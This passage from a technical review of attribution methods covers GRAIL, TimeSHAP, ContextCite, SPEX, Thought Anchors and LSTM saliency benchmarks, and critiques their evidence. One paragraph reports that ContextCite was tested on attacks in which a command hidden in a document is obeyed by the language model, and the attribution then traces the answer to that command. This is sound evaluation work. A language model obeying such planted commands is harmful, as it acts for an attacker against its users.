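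3. **Regenerate what is absent.** To remove a feature, GRAIL draws a new value for it from a reference group, by default normal examples. A conditional generator then redraws the region to fit both the kept and the new values. The default generator is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, and it also uses the samples on either side so that the edges join up.
4. **Calculate Owen values.** The value v(S) of a set of features S is the model's average output over many redrawn signals in which only the features in S keep their real values. GRAIL divides the output among the features on this basis.
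5. **Report the residual.** A signal redrawn from all its real features still differs slightly from the original. The residual, ρ = f(x) − v(N), where N is the set of all features, is the part of the output that the features can't reproduce.

Owen values are nested Shapley values that average a feature's effect only over orders in which the features of each region enter consecutively. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the T wave is abnormal and either the height or the width of the QRS complex is abnormal, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with all three abnormalities, ordinary Shapley values average over six orders and give the T wave ⅔, QRS height ⅙ and QRS width ⅙. Four of those orders keep the two QRS features together, and averaging over these gives ½, ¼ and ¼. The QRS complex as a whole then gets ½, the same as if it were a single input. With ordinary Shapley values, splitting it into two features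 reduces its share from ½ to ⅓.

For an early extra beat from the lower chambers, GRAIL assigned the QRS complex +5.70 log-odds towards the "abnormal" class, including +4.16 for the complex's raised level. The QRS complex scored highest in 31 of 40 such beats.

Unlike a heat map of the signal alone, GRAIL can also score inputs that aren't part of the signal. In a model that detects thickened heart muscle, the patient's age had an average absolute score of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex. Changing only the age to a reference value moved the output by 1.15 on average, which confirms that the model relied on age.

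Menadjiev and colleagues report a residual of zero on every dataset, but their design guarantees this. They add an extra input for each region that restores its exact original shape, and this input accounts for whatever the named features miss. On recordings from an engine sensor, the named features received only 18% of the total credit with the default generator and about half with a rougher one. The named features' share of credit is therefore a better guide to the explanation's readability than the residual is.

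### Two removal procedures, two rankings

Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six datasets. Synth and Mixed are artificial, ECG and LUDB contain heartbeats, and FordA and Wafer come from industrial sensors. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between each region's score and the change in the model's output when that region was removed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means that removing regions with higher scores tended to change the output less.

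The test used two removal procedures. One redraws the region with GRAIL's generator to keep the input on-manifold. The other replaces the region with filler that isn't meant to be realistic.

| Dataset | GRAIL, redrawn | Best other method, redrawn | GRAIL, spliced | Best other method, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.57 |
| Mixed | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ECG | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
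| LUDB | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| FordA | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Wafer | 0.54 | 0.11 | −0.08 | 0.34 |

On all six datasets, GRAIL beats every other method when the test redraws regions but trails the best of them when the test splices. The reversal is sharpest on Synth, where GRAIL falls from first place to last and the scores of all twelve other methods change from negative to positive. C-SHAP, which scores properties of the whole series such as its trend, is near the bottom under both procedures, so the order among those twelve is not simply reversed.

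The paper's overview states that GRAIL "still wins on real data" when the test splices, but in the paper's own results GRAIL ranks ninth of 13 on ECG and last on FordA, both real datasets. A later passage correctly claims only that GRAIL roughly matches C-SHAP and one other recent method on ECG.

The reversal occurs because the methods do well on tests that resemble their own calculations. GRAIL's scores depend on how the model reacts when the generator redraws a region, and the first test measures the same reaction with the same generator. Many of the other methods use zeros, averages or similar fillers, which are closer to splicing. The linear experiments of Janzing and of Chen, described earlier, were circular in the same way.

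Changing only GRAIL's generator gives further evidence. On Synth, Menadjiev and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with one of two neural networks, a variational autoencoder or a diffusion model. When the test redrew regions, faithfulness fell from 0.66 to 0.61 with the autoencoder and to 0.43 with the diffusion model. When the test spliced, faithfulness rose from −0.09 to 0.34 and 0.44, respectively. The diffusion model ran with much less compute, which explains part of its drop in the first test.

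A faithfulness score depends on both the attribution method and the procedure used to remove features, so a score of 0.87 is uninformative without the procedure. A comparison between methods can favour whichever one replaces removed features with the same values as the test. The choice of measure can matter too. *Don't get me wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2025) compared nine saliency methods on six real datasets with five measures, and no method consistently came out ahead.

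### How realistic are the redrawn signals?

Redrawing is in principle the better way to test how a model responds to realistic inputs, but it depends on a good generator, and GRAIL's has known faults. The generator fitted Synth worse than ECG because it produces smooth curves, while much of a Synth series is independent noise. GRAIL's redrawn regions are therefore less realistic on Synth, the dataset where it has its widest lead.

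The generator is also miscalibrated. If its uncertainty were right, a tenth of real values would fall in the lowest tenth of its predictions, half in the lower half, and so on. Menadjiev and colleagues found that the largest gap between the actual and expected shares ranged from 23 to 40 percentage points, even though faithfulness scores were high. They conclude that the generator's average prediction is good enough to produce useful attributions, but its error bars can't be trusted.

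The claim that every redrawn signal is plausible is also doubtful, because a heartbeat may look unrealistic as a whole even when each region looks realistic. The generator matches a region to the signal at its edges without otherwise accounting for the other regions. For example, it can put a normal T wave after an abnormally wide QRS complex, although a wide QRS complex usually changes the T wave as well.

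GRAIL is weaker when it finds the regions itself. On ECG, its faithfulness under redrawing fell from 0.83 with the cardiologists' regions to 0.50 with discovered ones. Ten of the twelve other methods scored above 0.50, although they had the advantage of using the cardiologists' regions. Badly placed boundaries also harm the generator, because it uses the samples at a region's edges to redraw what lies between them. Wafer, which has no expert annotations, was the exception. Discovered regions scored 0.77 there, against 0.54 for GRAIL's standard configuration.

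Computation time is another constraint. Explaining one heartbeat took 2.4 seconds with one electrode lead and 94 seconds with three, even with a reduced number of samples. Menadjiev and colleagues also trained a network to predict the scores directly. It is hundreds of times faster, but its scores are less faithful in tests that redraw regions. They have not yet tested whether doctors find any of these explanations useful.

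### Features that lie at no time step

Even perfectly chosen regions can't capture every feature. Suppose a classifier separates slow vibrations from fast ones. Every part of the recording helps to establish the frequency, but no single part contains it. Removing one cycle may not change the classification, because the remaining cycles still reveal the frequency. Similarly, no single part contains a trend that spans the whole recording.

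*Post-Hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series* (Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi, 2023) called such properties latent features and tested whether saliency maps could reveal them. It used integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference input. A longer version of the study, *What about the Latent Space?*, describes ten experiments on artificial series made by adding sine waves. In four, the class depended on a short shape at the beginning, middle or end of the series, or at a random position. In the other six, it depended on the waves' frequency, phase (the starting point of the cycle) or amplitude.

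The saliency maps failed systematically when the class depended on a latent feature, even though the classifiers had usually learned that feature. All six classifiers exceeded 90% accuracy on frequency and amplitude, and four exceeded 95% on phase. The other two, both LSTMs, got only 52% and 54% on phase. They hadn't learned the feature, so their saliency maps could not have shown it. Schröder and colleagues also ran tests on real machine data with known latent patterns.

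They recommended comparing several methods and, if the heat maps made no sense, looking at a similar series from the other class. In their examples, such pairs correctly showed differences in phase and amplitude. They also suggested that if experts already suspect a particular feature matters, it should be calculated first and given to the model as an input.

The 2023 paper stated that, to its authors' knowledge, no existing method could highlight latent features in a trained classifier. But Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues (2020), in *timeXplain*, had already applied SHAP to frequencies and to statistics of a series. Attribution to frequencies works because a Fourier transform rewrites any series of T values as a sum of waves:

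xₜ = a₀ + Σₖ [ aₖ cos(2πkt/T) + bₖ sin(2πkt/T) ]

The pair (aₖ, bₖ) gives the strength and phase of the wave that completes k cycles. An attribution method can treat each pair, or a band of neighbouring frequencies, as one input. To remove an input, the method sets its pair or pairs to zero, converts the remaining waves back into a series, and runs the unchanged model on it. Integrated gradients also works here because the conversion is differentiable, and its scores still add up to the change in output. Schröder and colleagues had already named integrated gradients as a candidate for this kind of redesign. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) addresses the problem of explaining models across multiple domains.

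C-SHAP (2025) uses broader concepts. As Menadjiev and colleagues describe it, it splits a series into trend, bias, scale, variance, and low and high frequencies, and calculates exact Shapley values for them, which is feasible because there are so few. The scores are easy to read but have no position, so they can show that high frequencies mattered but not when. In the GRAIL comparison, C-SHAP scored 0.66 on ECG when the test redrew regions, close to the best result apart from GRAIL's, and −0.40 on Synth, the worst.

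Other methods let the user or a network choose the features. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) has the user define meaningful features, trains a second model to predict the original model's forecasts from them, and calculates SHAP values for that second model, so the explanations are only as faithful as the second model is to the original. *EXCODER* (2026) uses networks that compress a series into a short string of codes from a learned set, and explains classifiers through those codes. This reduces the number of inputs, but someone still has to work out what each code represents.

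Frequencies and concepts also need replacement values. In a recording of a regular heartbeat at 60 beats per minute, the slowest wave repeats once per second. Setting that wave to zero changes the voltage throughout the recording, including the pauses between beats, and leaves a signal that no heart would produce.

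## How can attribution cope with long inputs whose parts change each other's meaning?

A recording with 50 channels and 50 time steps contains 2,500 values. If each value is a separate part of the input, the parts form 2²⁵⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 753 digits. An exact Shapley value depends on the model's output for every subset. Decision trees and a few other kinds of model allow a shortcut, but deep networks in general do not, so software has to sample the subsets, group the parts or prune parts that seem unimportant.

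Even exact values give each part a single score, which can't show that two words mean something different together than apart. Scoring combinations as well adds to the computation, because a thousand words form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

### Sampling, grouping and pruning

Sampling random orders of the parts keeps every part but makes the scores noisy. Each order of 2,500 parts takes 2,500 model calls, because the parts enter one at a time, and gives only one measurement per part. Halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

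Grouping inputs before sampling reduces the number of parts. Merging all 50 channels within each ten-step window leaves five parts and only 32 subsets, but the scores no longer show which channel or which step within the window mattered.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim, in *TSHAP* (2025), took grouping to its limit. They slide a window along the series and treat the window as one part and everything outside it as the other. Two parts have only four subsets, so the window's Shapley value is exact:

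φ(w) = ½ × [ f(whole series) − f(series without w) + f(w alone) − f(everything replaced) ]

The method divides each window's score by the window's length, then scores each time step by averaging the results over all windows that contain it. The window scores are exact Shapley values only for the two-part comparison. Suppose a model outputs 1 if three separate windows are all intact, and 0 otherwise. If the three windows are treated as three parts, each has a Shapley value of ⅓, but the two-part formula gives each window ½, for a total of 1.5.

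On 30 artificial series of 200 steps, TSHAP's scores had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the correct attributions, where 1 means identical proportions, and took 6 seconds. WindowSHAP with fixed windows reached 0.80 in 534 seconds. But WindowSHAP's sliding version also scored 0.91 and took 9 seconds, so TSHAP's advantage over the method most similar to it is small. The choice of values to replace parts of the input made a much bigger difference. When Le Nguyen and Ifrim used zeros instead of training examples, TSHAP's similarity fell to −0.17. In a separate check, 42 of 49 trained classifiers assigned more than 95% confidence to one class when their input was all zeros.

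The main idea of *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) is pruning. The paper explains a recurrent network that uses a customer's history of logins, payments and changes to account settings to flag payments from stolen bank accounts. Ordinary KernelSHAP changes only the latest event and leaves the hidden state as it was, so the latest event gets all the credit. TimeSHAP changes events anywhere in the history. It replaces a removed event with training averages, so it has the trouble with correlated steps described earlier.

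TimeSHAP shortens the history by splitting it into an older and a recent block and calculating each block's Shapley value from four subsets. It starts with the split just before the latest event and moves it back in time until the older block's Shapley value drops below a chosen tolerance. It then treats all events before that point as one part with a single Shapley value. Bento and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 histories that the network had flagged, sampling up to 32,000 subsets for each.

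| | No pruning | Tolerance 0.025 | Tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of parts | 138.5 | 14 | 9 |
| Largest number of parts | 2,187 | 1,130 | 879 |
| Histories short enough for exact values | 10% | 58% | 79% |
| Standard deviation over ten runs, relative to the mean | 1.71 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

At the chosen tolerance of 0.025, the standard deviation is still about as large as the mean, so a single run can be far off. The method also loses detail about old events by merging them, on the assumption that they rarely matter. Opposite effects within a merged block can cancel out, as in WindowSHAP's dynamic version. When an old event does matter, pruning merges few events, which may be why one history still had 1,130 parts.

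In one history of 286 events, TimeSHAP merged the oldest 277 together. It gave the highest score, 0.48, to a change of account settings four events before the payment under review, and only 0.001 to the payment itself. A login and another payment had followed the change, and this sequence is a known pattern in stolen accounts.

To score single values, TimeSHAP has to merge inputs further. It finds the important events and features, scores separately only the values of important features in important events, and merges the others. In the paper's illustration, this reduces 600 values (60 events with 10 features each) to 13 groups. A value that matters within an otherwise unimportant event gets no score of its own.

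### What a single score hides

Suppose a sentiment model reads the phrase "not bad". Its output is 0 with neither word, −0.2 with only "not", −0.8 with only "bad" and +0.6 with both. Adding "not" first changes the output by −0.2, and adding it after "bad" changes it by +1.4. The Shapley value of "not" is the average of these changes, 0.6. For "bad" the changes are −0.8 and +0.8, so its Shapley value is 0. This makes "bad" seem irrelevant, although removing it from the phrase lowers the output from 0.6 to −0.2.

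An interaction term measures what the pair adds beyond the separate effects of its words:

0.6 − (−0.2) − (−0.8) + 0 = 1.6

The Shapley value of each word is its separate effect plus half of the interaction term, which gives −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6 for "not" and −0.8 + 0.8 = 0 for "bad". The separate effects and the interaction term together reproduce all four outputs, but the two Shapley values don't. The best linear model, which uses the Shapley values as weights and adds a constant of −0.4, doesn't reproduce them either.

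| Words present | Model's output | Sum of Shapley values | Best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "bad" | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

R² is a common faithfulness score for such predictions. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average output, and negative for anything worse. The linear model scores 0.36. The Shapley values match the full phrase exactly but are off by 0.8 for each word alone, so they score −0.28.

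### Tracing an answer to its sources

A linear model can still be useful for long texts if the parts contribute almost independently. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied one to a language model that answers questions about a document, to find the sentences that caused the answer. These may differ from the sentences that support it, since a sentence the model misreads can cause an answer it doesn't support.

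ContextCite deletes a random half or so of the document's sentences and measures how probable the original answer still is. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, it fits a linear model with one weight per sentence. The model predicts the logit of the probability p, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear model's output can go above 1 or below 0 but a probability can't. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero, so if only a handful of sentences matter, a few dozen model calls are enough to find them. In one example, 32 calls were enough for 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

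Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with two small language models on news articles averaging 32 sentences, sets of short documents averaging 42, and Wikipedia articles averaging 166, with a maximum of 872. With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning, both in removal tests and in predicting the effect of random deletions. Attention came close for one model but did poorly for the other.

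Attribution can be tested with planted instructions because the correct answer is known. If an attacker hides a command in a document and the language model obeys it, that command should get the highest score. ContextCite ranked the command first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On the smaller Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90% and 85% of attacks in two sets of about 20 each.

These attacks suit a linear model because a single sentence is responsible. Suppose instead that two passages matter and the answer's score is either 0 or 1. In one document, the score is 1 only if both passages are present. In another, either passage is enough. The best linear fit to all four combinations gives each passage a weight of 0.5 in both documents. Yet deleting one passage lowers the score to 0 in the first document and changes nothing in the second. The interaction terms separate the two cases, since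 they are +1 when both passages are required and −1 when either is enough.

Such redundancy also weakens the evidence for sparsity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if deleting it alone changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two. If two sentences state the same fact, both may fail that test.

### Finding interactions among a thousand words

Methods that list every possible interaction become impractical beyond about 20 parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reaches about a thousand by assuming that only a few sets of words matter and that these sets are small, usually fewer than five words. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", the single-word scores for "never" and "fails" are both positive, but the praise comes from the two words together.

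SPEX rewrites the model's output as a sum with one term for every set T of words:

f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T), summed over all sets T

Here S is the set of words left in the text, and the exponent is the number of words of T in S, so the term for T changes sign each time another of its words appears. The Fourier coefficients F(T) for "not bad" are −0.1 for the empty set, −0.3 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.4 for the pair. With both words present, the sum is −0.1 + 0.3 − 0 + 0.4 = 0.6. The interaction term is four times the pair's coefficient. Shapley values depend only on the coefficients of sets with an odd number of words, so the 0.4 does not affect either word's score.

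The difficulty is to find the few large coefficients among 2ⁿ. SPEX does this in three steps.

1. **Sort the coefficients into bins.** SPEX runs the model on 256 masked versions of the text, chosen by a random rule. The outputs reveal 256 sums, each of which combines many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
2. **Identify the set behind each sum.** SPEX repeats the runs with certain words switched from present to absent or the reverse. A switch reverses the sign of a coefficient if it affects an odd number of words in that coefficient's set. The pattern of signs over many switches identifies the set. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication, so it can still identify the set when noise has reversed some of the signs.
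3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX uses three independent sortings. Removing an identified coefficient from all three can leave another large one alone in its bin.

The number of model calls grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but it is high even for short texts. A text of 8 to 11 words takes 16,128 calls, and one of around 1,000 to 2,000 words takes 43,008. For texts of up to 14 words, running the model on every subset of the words would take fewer calls.

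Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 random masks per text in three tasks: classifying film reviews, answering questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP), and answering questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA).

| Task and length | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
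| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SPEX's advantage is that it works on texts too long for older interaction methods. For the longest reviews, it used an average of only 82 coefficients. On short texts it had no clear advantage. With 16 to 31 words, an older method that lists all sets of up to three words scored 0.98, and SPEX scored 0.97.

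SHAP's negative scores are less serious than they look, because Shapley values must add up to the output for the full text but need not predict the output for other subsets of its words, as the "not bad" example showed. A random mask also hides about half the words, which leaves a text unlike anything a person would write. SPEX learns from the same kind of mask, so the test favours it, just as GRAIL's redrawing test favoured GRAIL.

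One case study offers a more independent check of SPEX's scores. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley heads away from the five people, then asked Llama-3.2-3B whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model gave the correct answer, "true", only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's final sentence, which says that pulling the lever might cause strain, even though this is a reason not to pull it. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%.

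### Fewer calls through decision trees

Tens of thousands of calls are too many for a large language model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse. This means that if a set of three words has a large coefficient, the pairs and single words within it usually do too. They checked this on film reviews and captioned images by removing one word or image patch at a time from each set with a large coefficient. On average, more than 80% of the smaller sets also had large coefficients.

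ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy.

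Decision trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one word at a time. For "not bad", a first split on "not" improves the prediction, and "bad" then makes a difference within each branch. If neither word had an effect on average, no first split would help, and the tree could easily miss the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when trees did poorly on an artificial function made of ten random sets of five inputs, without any of the smaller sets inside them.

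For n parts, the experiments used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n calls, which is 768 to 3,072 for a document of 64 sentences and 9,216 to 36,864 for a review of 512 words. ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, the same kind of linear fit that ContextCite uses. As the number of calls grew, LASSO stopped improving but ProxySPEX did not, which suggests that the linear model was limited by its inability to represent interactions rather than by a shortage of data. It is unclear which size of Llama produced the question-answering results, because the main text names versions with 8 billion weights and the appendix names one with 3 billion.

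Discarding small coefficients can also make the scores less accurate. ProxySPEX keeps just enough coefficients to cover 95% of the total squared size, but a Shapley value or interaction score can depend on many coefficients that are individually small. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) therefore introduces ProxySHAP, which calculates the scores directly from the trees. As ProxySPEX keeps more coefficients, its results approach those of ProxySHAP, but the calculation becomes much slower. An optional last step in ProxySPEX refits the kept coefficients to the language model's outputs, which can correct their sizes but can't add an interaction that the trees missed.

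A list of 200 interactions is also hard to read, as the SPEX and ProxySPEX papers both acknowledge. In one HotpotQA document of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators produced a flat list, which doesn't show how the sentences combine. The comparison can therefore confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that it found the right interactions.

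### Which sentences matter in a chain of reasoning?

The methods above explain how a model responds to a fixed text. But reasoning models write a long series of steps before they answer, and each sentence depends on the ones before it. Masking an early sentence while keeping the later ones leaves a text the model might never have written.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) scores a sentence by replacing it with others that the model writes itself, so the text stays on-manifold, meaning that the model could really have produced it. The model writes 100 new continuations from the point just before the sentence, each up to a final answer. Those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original are kept, and their answers are compared with the answers from 100 continuations that include the original sentence. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the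 two distributions of answers, a measure of how much they differ.

The study covered 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence takes about 14,400 continuations for one solution. The model has to generate each continuation, which can run to thousands of words, whereas a ContextCite call only scores an existing answer.

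In one problem, a model must find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model first calculates 20, using four bits for each of the five digits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Sentence 13 of the model's reasoning introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and from there the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. An older technique, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

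The two techniques also disagree in general. Forced answers make calculations look most important, while resampling favours sentences that set a plan or express doubt about an earlier step. A sentence that the answer needs can still get a low resampling score. If the model leaves out a necessary calculation, for example, it will often do it a few sentences later and reach the same answer.

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including effects that pass through later sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. As a third measure, they found the attention heads (the separate attention calculations within a layer) that focus on a few earlier sentences, and recorded which ones.

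The numerical agreement between methods is weak, although Bogdan and colleagues describe the results as consistent. The rank correlation with resampling was 0.20 for blocked attention and 0.22 for the attention heads. For sentences fewer than five apart, where direct effects should dominate, the correlation for blocked attention rose to 0.34. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. But blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the attention scores depend partly on a sentence's position in the solution.

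*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention-head measure to a model half the size and again found that many of the influential sentences express planning or reflection. Because it didn't use resampling, it can't show that changing those sentences would change the answer. Resampling can also miss influential sentences, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. If either of two sentences would be enough to lead the model to its answer, replacing only one doesn't change the answer, so both score close to zero.

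## Do saliency maps find the inputs that a sequence model used?

Researchers can test a saliency map on artificial data in which only certain inputs carry information. They fill a series with random noise, plant a signal at a known place and train a network to detect it. If the network succeeds on new examples, it must have used at least part of the signal, because nothing else in the series could help. A good map should highlight the part that the network used.

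Saliency maps for time series have mostly done badly on tests of this kind. The same tests have also exposed faults in the removal test, which researchers usually use instead when they don't know the right answer.

### Why the gradient fades in an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a second vector beside its hidden state, the cell state c, as a long-term memory. It updates this memory at every step:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ

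The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old memory to keep. The new content c̃ₜ comes from the current input and the previous hidden state, and the input gate iₜ sets how much of it to add.

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out what this does to gradient saliency. Because an input at step t reaches the output S at the last step n only through the hidden states in between, its gradient is a product with one factor for each later step:

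∂S/∂xₜ = ∂S/∂hₙ × [ ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ ] × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

Most terms inside the bracketed factors contain a learned weight matrix. These terms shrink toward zero over many steps if the matrix's largest eigenvalue (roughly, how much repeated multiplication stretches a vector) is below 1. The remaining gradient depends on the forget gate f, because the direct route through the cell state multiplies the gradient by f at every step. If f is 0.9 throughout, about 0.5% of the gradient remains after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰), compared with about 60% if f is 0.99.

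However, a small gradient for an early input can be correct. A cell that keeps 90% of its memory at each step has lost 99.5% of what it stored 50 steps earlier, so changing that early input would barely change the output. To show that a saliency map is wrong to give an early input a low score, an experiment needs a network that used that input.

### The box experiments

Ismail and colleagues generated series of random noise with 100 steps and 100 channels. They then chose a box covering some of the channels over a range of steps, and added 1 to every value inside it for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The box lay in the first 30 steps, the middle 40 or the last 30. They measured the overlap between each gradient map and the absolute values of the input, where 0 means no overlap and 1 a perfect match. The table gives each network's accuracy, followed by the overlap.

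| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 53.4%, 0.000 | 98.6%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, 0.002 | 100%, 0.001 | 100%, 0.002 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, 0.103 | 100%, 0.124 | 100%, 0.110 |

The early-box test is poor evidence against saliency maps, even though its result looks the worst. The LSTM's accuracy was 53.4%, and guessing would give 50%, so the model had hardly learned the signal and its map could not be expected to highlight the box. The LSTM also did no better than 49% to 52% in three other tests, in which the box changed place between series or consisted of three smaller boxes, so those tests are poor evidence too.

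The middle box gives the clearest evidence that saliency maps can miss inputs the model used. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, which it could do only by using the box, yet the overlap between the saliency map and the box was 0.000.

The overlap score exaggerates the failure. Its target includes the noise outside the box, so even a perfect outline of the box would score well below 1. A map with small values also scores badly, even if they are in the right places. A second measure in the paper is the distance from an ideal map that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. A blank map has a distance of exactly 1, and a distance above 1 means more saliency lies outside the box than inside. The LSTM's distance was 1.003 for the middle box and 0.985 for the late one, which again fits a bias towards late steps.

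The gradient may still have correctly measured the effect of changing a single value. A network with a fading memory can recognise the box by adding up many of its values, but be more sensitive to any one value of the noise that follows. The map would then describe the network's sensitivity correctly, but a doctor who read it as the basis for the decision would look at the wrong part of the input.

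Fading over time can't explain every low score in the table. Max pooling takes each hidden unit's largest value over all steps, which gives early steps a direct route to the output. The network with max pooling learned all three boxes, but its overlap was as low for the late box as for the early one. A more likely reason is that max pooling passes each unit's gradient back through a single step, which leaves most of the box blank.

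The bias has reappeared in later work. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiment, and an ordinary LSTM's maps again improved as the box moved later in the sequence. The bias disappeared with a training procedure that hides inputs with small gradients and penalises the network if its output changes. Löffler and colleagues left LSTMs out of their classification experiments because early trials gave noisy or vanishing saliency.

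### A remedy that changes the network

The 2019 paper's remedy is input-cell attention, which lets the LSTM read a weighted mix of all inputs so far at each step, instead of only the current one. Since the mix at the last step can include the first input, the gradient can reach that input without passing back through every step. Applying attention only at the last ten steps delayed the gradient's fading but didn't prevent it.

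The remedy produces a new network with more readable maps. It doesn't explain an LSTM that a hospital already uses.

Ismail and colleagues also tried both networks on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. Each recording covered a task and the rest period after it, and the networks had to identify the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance, so the rest period contained no useful information. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the top tenth of the LSTM's saliency maps came from the rest period.

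Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the inputs that ranked highest in the other network's maps lowered it by 6%. The LSTM therefore seems to have depended on earlier brain activity that its own maps missed. This is the best evidence in the paper that the problem affects real data, although it relies on a removal test.

### Seventy datasets with planted signals

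*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) extended the box experiments to 70 datasets by combining ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background, such as plain noise, sine waves and series in which each value depends on the previous one. Every series had 50 channels and 50 steps. The signal stayed in place in some layouts and moved in others, and the smallest signals covered less than 5% of the values.

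They applied ten attribution methods to a temporal convolutional network, a transformer, and LSTMs with and without input-cell attention, and used randomly shuffled maps as a control. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95%, which avoids the problem with the early box.

To score a map, they marked the highest-ranked inputs that together held a given share of its total saliency, and calculated two quantities:

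- Precision is the saliency of the marked inputs that belong to the signal, divided by the saliency of all marked inputs.
- Recall is the same numerator divided by the saliency of all inputs that belong to the signal.

Suppose four inputs have saliencies of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the first and third belong to the signal. The first two inputs hold 80% of the saliency, so marking that share selects them. Precision is 5/8, or 0.63, because 5 of the 8 marked units of saliency belong to the signal, and recall is 5/6, or 0.83, because the signal has 6 units in total. The benchmark's scores are the areas under the curves produced by varying the marked share from 0 to 100%.

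Because recall is weighted by saliency, inputs with zero saliency don't count against it. If the third input's saliency were 0 instead of 1, recall would rise to 5/5, although the map would now miss that input completely. An LSTM map that assigns zero saliency to all early steps therefore loses no recall for missing them.

Precision and recall depended more on the network than on the attribution method, and no method was consistently best. For LSTMs, removing the top-ranked inputs reduced accuracy about as much as removing random inputs. The most consistent error was that many maps marked the right time steps but included nearly all the channels in them, so recall over channels was very high and precision very low.

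Researchers still evaluate methods this way. *CoLaX* (2026) reports areas under precision and recall curves, and the package *xaitimesynth* (2026) lets researchers test attribution methods on time series with planted answers. Newer results have not overturned the benchmark's findings on general-purpose methods. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), which promotes a competing method, reports that integrated gradients marked needlessly large areas on FreqShapes, a planted dataset. The bird-outline experiments described earlier also found serious errors.

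### Right step, wrong channels

Ismail and colleagues gave the same series to an ordinary image network to find out why the maps had marked too many channels. The maps for this network picked out the informative channels. Its small filters slide across both channels and time, whereas the filters of a temporal convolutional network slide only along time, and each one reads all the channels at once.

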